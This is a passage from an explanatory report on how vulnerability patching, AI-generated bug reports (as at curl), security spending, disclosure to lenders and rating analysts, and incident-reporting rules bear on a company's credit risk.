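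If the list of exceptions keeps growing, or managers renew the same ones every quarter, the company has probably stopped trying to fix those machines.

### Old flaws and forgotten systems

A good average can hide a few old flaws. If a company fixes 95 flaws in five days each and the other five in 400 days each, its median is five days and its mean is about 25. Many reports count only completed repairs, so they leave out the five old flaws while they are still open. The mean is then only five days, and it rises when somebody fixes an old flaw. Managers judged on that figure have a reason to leave the old flaws alone. The age of the oldest open KEV reveals the problem.

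Fully fixing KEVs appears to be getting harder, based on Verizon's figures. Organizations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for full resolution rose to 43 days, according to CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop. The last few machines probably take the longest to fix, and an attacker can exploit any one that remains unpatched.

Some systems never get onto the list. A department may set up a server for a short project and forget it, or a company may buy a competitor without learning about all of its websites. Typically, an outside scan finds something the security team doesn't recognize. Cloud bills, domain registrations and security certificates can reveal others. CISA makes agencies confirm their public addresses and domain names every quarter, and a company could do the same. AI can help with this search. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security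 Alliance told TechTarget that it is very good at finding the one place where a company missed a patch.

### AI-generated reports at curl

Reviewing reports of flaws also takes staff time. The developers of curl, the data-transfer tool, started paying outsiders for reports in April 2019. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The program closed on 31 January 2026 because of the flood of worthless AI-generated reports that Moody's described in March.

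The problem was already changing by the time Moody's published. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the false reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that identified a real vulnerability had recovered to about 15–16%. In October, he described the new challenge as "high volume, high quality" (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

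Good reports take more work than bad ones. Each takes hours or days to assess, though the repair is usually quick, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In October 2026, curl received about 10 reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October. At four hours each, that would occupy five people full time. The developers decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public and keep only the serious ones private. On 5 November, an automated email from Anthropic's scanning service listed 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

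Moody's was right that AI-generated reports can overwhelm a team, but its explanation is out of date for curl, where many of the reports are now correct and deleting junk is no longer enough. Most borrowers don't offer rewards for reporting security flaws, but the scanners they buy also produce long lists of findings. A growing backlog of findings that nobody has assessed is the sign of trouble, because it can include the weakness that most needs fixing.

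A company that uses curl then has to install the repaired versions, but it usually doesn't need to hurry. Stenberg noted this spring that curl's last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. If the company ranks its flaws, it can leave most curl updates to the normal schedule and have more time for its gateway than if it tried to patch everything immediately.

### Fixing flaws before release

Moody's considers "secure-by-design" development the most durable remedy. Developers look for weaknesses while designing and writing a program instead of at the end, so fewer flaws reach customers and fewer customers have to patch.

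AI code review tools are useful because they can comment on each change before developers accept it. In May, Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to 10 months. Review tools often spot another problem or two after human reviewers have finished. Stenberg still considers human reviews much better overall, and curl uses both.

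AI reviewers report flaws that aren't real and miss ones that are. Claude Mythos's first scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's developers agreed with only one. In August, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more to report. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that the security company Aisle then ran its own system and found six more published flaws. Aisle was advertising its product, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), by curl developer Stenberg, credits the company with 35 published flaws in about a year. An empty scan from one tool is therefore weak evidence that code is safe.

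AI can also add flaws to software. Moody's cites 2025 research by the security company Veracode in which AI models introduced a known kind of flaw in 45% of coding tasks. Newer models may do better, but a borrower that lets AI write its software should still have someone review the code.

Secure-by-design practices help most at companies that write their own software. A borrower that buys nearly all its software can ask its suppliers about these practices, but asking won't fix the servers it already has.

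### The cost of the work

Moody's cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that many organizations need to raise cybersecurity spending to as much as twice its present level, or more. Bain thinks planned increases of about 10% a year fall far short. At that rate, a budget takes a little over seven years to double. Moody's repeats the estimate without testing it. Bain benefits if companies conclude their problem is large, because it sells advice to companies facing this kind of decision.

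Suppose the example company spends $10 million a year on security. Doubling that would cost another $10 million, while its expected direct loss from serious attacks is about $2.3 million a year, even after AI doubles the odds. On average, the extra spending wouldn't pay for itself even if it prevented every serious attack, so these figures don't support doubling the whole budget. A cautious board might still spend more than they justify, because they leave out smaller incidents and the chance that a 13-week stoppage puts the company in breach of its loan terms.

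Cheaper measures are easier to justify. Unpatched flaws gave the company a 3.1% yearly chance of a serious attack when attackers moved faster and used twice as many flaws. Halving that chance would save about $0.9 million a year on average. The inventory, the disconnections and the most urgent patches might cost less than that, since they mostly take staff time. Replacing old systems costs far more, and Moody's warns that it can divert money from new products.

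Moody's expects the extra spending to take a considerably larger share of revenue and profit at small financial firms than at big banks with modern systems, because small firms have less business to spread the cost over. If a scanning tool and the staff to run it cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.025% of sales at the $2 billion example company and 1% at a company with $50 million in sales.

A small company has fewer systems to protect, and it can move some of them to a cloud provider that installs the updates. That is often cheaper than hiring a specialist, though the company still has to control who can log in, keep its own backups and switch off the old server after the move.

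## Showing lenders, rating analysts and the board what has been done

An outside scan will eventually show that a company has patched its public servers, but not that it can rebuild its ordering system from backups or that it has taken administrator rights away from 150 employees. Lenders who don't know about these improvements will probably charge the company as if it hadn't made them.

Suppose a bank thinks half the companies like the example company have good security and half have bad. It would add 2 basis points to the spread for the good ones and 12 for the bad ones, but it can't tell them apart, so it adds 7 for everyone. A company that improves its security and tells nobody still pays the 7. If it can prove the improvement, the added spread falls to 2 basis points, which saves $450,000 a year on $900 million of debt. Once companies with good security start proving it, the bank also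 has reason to suspect those that stay silent.

### Evidence that disclosure makes borrowing cheaper

*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* tested this idea on 1,933 listed US companies from 2006 to 2018, leaving out banks, insurers and real estate firms. The researchers searched annual reports for security terms. Two assistants then read the matches to separate companies that described an investment from those that described only the risks. About 42% of the companies disclosed an investment at least once.

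Companies that disclose may also be better run, which could lower their borrowing costs for other reasons. The study therefore used comment letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which reviews each listed company's filings at least once every three years and sends a letter if something needs clarifying. Security spending doesn't trigger these reviews, but companies under review tend to disclose more about everything. The researchers measured financing costs over the 30 days after the annual report's release. Investors don't learn of a review until it ends, so they can react only to what the company puts in the report.

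The letters may have improved other parts of the report too. The researchers adjusted for this by counting the items each company filled in across its accounts, a fairly crude measure of how well a company explains itself.

The study's main result is that disclosing companies had a 7.6% lower cost of capital, the weighted average of what a company pays for debt and equity. That is a fall of about 64 basis points from an average of 8.5%. But the separate results convert to falls of about 17 to 20 basis points for debt and 38 to 48 for equity, and a weighted average wouldn't normally fall by more than both of its parts. The 7.6% also depends on a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, which is impossible if every company's cost of capital lay between 6.5% and 11.8%, the range given in the same table. A borrower needs the debt figure, which doesn't have this problem.

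A rate 17 to 20 basis points lower would save the example company $1.5 million to $1.8 million a year once it had refinanced all its debt. That estimate may be too high. Choi and colleagues found a difference of only 4 to 13 basis points when a borrower's own cyber risk changed substantially, and describing security in an annual report shouldn't affect borrowing costs more than changing the security itself.

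One of the study's own checks also gives weak support to the debt result. The researchers reran the analysis as if each company had disclosed a year earlier than it did, which should have shown no effect. The false dates had almost no effect for equity, but for debt they produced a slightly larger estimate than the true dates did. The margin of error was so wide that this could be chance. A second method is more reassuring because it also found cheaper debt, this time by comparing 574 first-time disclosers with companies that had never disclosed but had similar financing costs over the previous three years.

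In the study, companies that bought security software without mentioning it had no significant reduction in financing costs, and neither did companies that listed cyber risks without saying what they had done about them. Disclosure helped more when its wording differed from other companies' in the industry, when more analysts followed the company, and when the company had actually invested in security. A borrower that no analyst follows is therefore likely to gain more from talking to its bank than from disclosure in its annual report.

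All of this predates a 2023 SEC rule that makes listed companies describe how they manage cyber risk. Now that they all have to do this, a general description probably helps a company less than it used to.

### What directors need

Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told TechTarget that security leaders should open board meetings with the systems that earn revenue or keep the business running, how long the company could do without them, and where its defenses fall short of that limit. Cochran said they should stop opening with vulnerabilities and patching figures.

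The example company can present its risk in numbers that directors understand without knowing what a KEV is. Its factory and ordering system support 60% of its sales, and each day without them costs about $1.3 million in profit. After about 23 days of outage and another $30 million for repairs, its debt would pass 4.0 times earnings, the limit it promised its lenders. A full insurance payout would extend that to about 42 days if lenders counted it as earnings. If the company needed 26 days to restore both systems in its last test, its recovery would be three days too slow without insurance.

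To track whether the gap is closing, Cochran suggests a small set of indicators:

- **Exploitable exposure.** The number of KEVs older than 45 days that outsiders can reach is a reasonable measure.
- **Patch delay.** This needs two figures, the share of flaws fixed by their deadline and the age of the oldest one still open.
- **Privileged access.** The company counts the accounts that can change important systems, including those belonging to suppliers and to automated software.
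- **Tested recovery time.** This is how long a rehearsal took, which may be much longer than the time in the written plan.

### What rating analysts and lenders need

Moody's cyber surveys are a good guide to what its analysts want to know. The third, in 2025, went to nearly 9,000 issuers and received 1,952 responses, according to Carrier Management. It covered governance, security operations, insurance and AI. Among the respondents, 28% had a senior cyber manager who reported to the chief executive or finance chief, 78% made daily backups, and 75% required a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, for every application. About 14% had never reviewed their software suppliers' security.

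In Moody's 2023 survey, issuers spent a median of 8% of their technology budgets on security, up from 5% in 2019 (Carrier Management, 2023). An unusually low share raises questions, but a high one may only mean that a company is catching up after years of neglect.

Some answers barely distinguish one company from another. Of the 102 insurers, brokers and asset managers that responded in 2025, about 97% had programs for managing patches and vulnerabilities, and 98% tested their incident response plans at least once a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An analyst would learn more from the date of a company's last recovery test, what failed and how long it took.

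The survey results are also companies' own answers rather than a formal assessment of their readiness, as Reinsurance News points out. Only 22% of issuers responded, and those with good security were probably more willing to respond. A company that matches the survey average may therefore have better security than the average issuer.

Analysts also need an incident history, including attacks that came through suppliers and what the company changed afterward. If the company leaves out an incident the analyst already knows about, the analyst will find the rest of its evidence harder to believe.

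Lenders want much of the same information, but their more immediate worry is whether the company can keep paying them during a stoppage. They need to know how much cash and unused bank credit it has, what its insurance covers, and how soon it would tell them about an attack. The company should check these statements before putting them in a loan agreement, because a false one could allow lenders to demand early repayment.

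### A one-page report for the example company

Here is what the example company might present to its board, with invented values.

| Measure | Six months ago | Now | Target | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEVs older than 45 days that outsiders can reach | 14 | 3 | 0 | Everyone |
| Age of the oldest | 410 days | 95 days | Under 14 days | Analysts |
| Flaws fixed by CISA's deadline | 35% | 70% | 95% | Directors, analysts |
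| Accounts with administrator rights | 240 | 90 | 60 | Directors |
| Tested time to restore the factory and ordering system | Not tested | 26 days | 14 days | Everyone |
| Stoppage that would break the debt limit, without insurance | 23 days | 23 days | Longer than recovery time | Directors, lenders |
| Cash and unused bank credit | $200m | $200m | At least $150m | Lenders |
| Insurance limit and deductible | $25m and $5m | $25m and $5m | Review at renewal | Lenders |
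| Yearly security spending | $10m | $10m | Set in next budget | Analysts |
| Incidents in the past year: direct, through suppliers | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Analysts, lenders |

The company has made good progress on patching, but its recovery time is still too long. Cutting it from 26 days to 14 would save about $16 million of profit in a serious attack. With a 4% chance of such an attack each year, that saves an average of about $0.6 million a year. Faster recovery would also keep the company within its debt limit. The board can compare these benefits with the cost of keeping spare machines ready.

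The three remaining old flaws deserve a question as well, because they might reduce the insurance payout.

A report like this is convincing only if the definitions stay the same from quarter to quarter, with a note whenever the scanner starts detecting more kinds of flaw. It also helps if someone outside the security team, such as an internal auditor, watches the recovery test and signs off on the result.

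### Whether boards will fund what rating agencies want

Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance expects the credit warning to make security budgets easier to win. "Even if you disagree completely with the credit agencies, you do what they say," he told TechTarget. He said boards know they must meet the agencies' requirements to get the capital they want.

This may well be true at a company whose rating is one notch above the lowest investment grade, or one that has to refinance next year. But the October warning, as reported, sets no patching standard for a board to meet. Downgrades are also rare. By October 2025, Moody's had counted only 25 cyber-related rating actions against 16 issuers, fewer than one in 500 of the issuers it surveyed, and it said victims had so far had the resources to cope.

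The potential savings on interest are also modest. Even by the disclosure study's more generous estimate, the example company would save less on interest than it expects to lose directly from attacks. A security chief who promises the board cheaper debt may lose the argument once the finance chief calculates the savings.

Shareholders may lose more than lenders. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) found that US companies reporting significant cyber incidents from 2022 to 2024 underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average, for a year or more. If the example company's shares were worth $1.5 billion, that would be about $75 million. The 5% figure is much larger than the 0.89% that Celeny and colleagues found around news of an incident, probably in part because ISS-Corporate looked only at significant incidents. Over a year, share prices also move for many reasons unrelated to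 hacking.

Security budgets were already rising before the October warning. Issuers in Moody's 2023 survey had increased theirs by 70% since 2019, and Moody's linked this to greater attention from senior executives. Mogull also recommends telling boards how the assumptions behind their budgets have changed, including how long the company has to patch and how likely it is to be a target. It seems better to start with this argument than with the rating warning, because it doesn't depend on what a rating agency might do.

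Spending money to please a rating agency can also improve a company's outside record more than its security. Suppose the example company moves 40 neglected servers behind a firewall. Their flaws would soon drop out of the scan data, and the company's outside record would look excellent. Strangers would find it harder to get in, but an intruder with an employee's password might still reach the servers, and recovery would still take 26 days.

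The temptation grows when pay depends on the result. Four in ten of the insurers and asset managers in Moody's 2025 survey tied the chief executive's pay to cybersecurity performance, up from 24% in 2023. A company that does this should include a measure that no outside scan can detect, such as tested recovery time.

### Correcting a scan without helping attackers

Before meeting lenders, a company should get the same scan they are likely to use and check every old flaw it lists. Each flaw will usually be in someone else's system, already fixed, shielded in some other way, or a real problem the company didn't know about.

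If a scan wrongly attributes a server to the company, the company can send the scanning firm a domain record or a contract showing who runs it. If the company has recently fixed a flaw, it can give the lender the date of the fix and wait for a later scan to reflect it. If a flaw is shielded but not yet repaired, the company needs to explain the shield and give a date for the permanent repair. The company should admit the real problems and fix them, because if it disputes everything, the lender has no reason to believe its valid objections.

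The full report is too revealing to publish. An attacker could use the fact that certain factory computers can't be patched until March, and criminals often base ransom demands on a victim's insurance. The company can give lenders and rating analysts the figures under a confidentiality agreement, without the product names and network addresses, which they don't need. Its annual report could say that it rebuilt its ordering system from backups in November and that the board reviewed the results. That is more specific than the usual wording but of little use to a hacker.

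Facts are also safer than boasts. After Equifax's 2017 breach, shareholders who sued the credit bureau cited its own claims of strong data security.

### Rules on reporting incidents

According to a guide from the SEC, listed US companies must disclose a material cyber incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this "without unreasonable delay". A company that discovered an attack on Monday the 1st and judged it material on Wednesday the 10th would have until Tuesday the 16th to file. It must describe the incident and its likely financial effect, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The attorney general can delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

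This rule may change. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from American financial trade groups, asked the SEC in April to revise its cyber disclosure requirements. According to LexBlog, trade associations want the agency to withdraw the incident rule because it makes companies disclose incidents before they know the facts, which can lead to lawsuits. They argue that investors would still learn of material incidents under older rules. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinize corporate cybersecurity.

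A separate American law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for private companies. The law spans 16 sectors, but the final rule could change which companies the law covers (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

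Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. The act's technical security requirements don't fully apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A borrower that only uses such products has no duty to report under the act, but one that sells connected machines may.

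Other EU laws can apply to the same attack. A bank that loses customer data may have to report under both the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms. The NIS2 Directive covers many providers of essential services. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed package that would let companies file all these reports through a single entry point. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that Parliament was still working on the data and privacy part of the package in May 2026.

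Most of these reports go to regulators, and a bank may never see them. Even a public 8-K could come two weeks after the attack began. A lender that wants to know sooner has to require notice in the loan agreement, for example within two business days if an attack stops a revenue-earning system for more than 24 hours. With a trigger that narrow, the company doesn't have to report every suspicious email, and the early notice gives both sides time to discuss cash and loan terms before the next payment is due.
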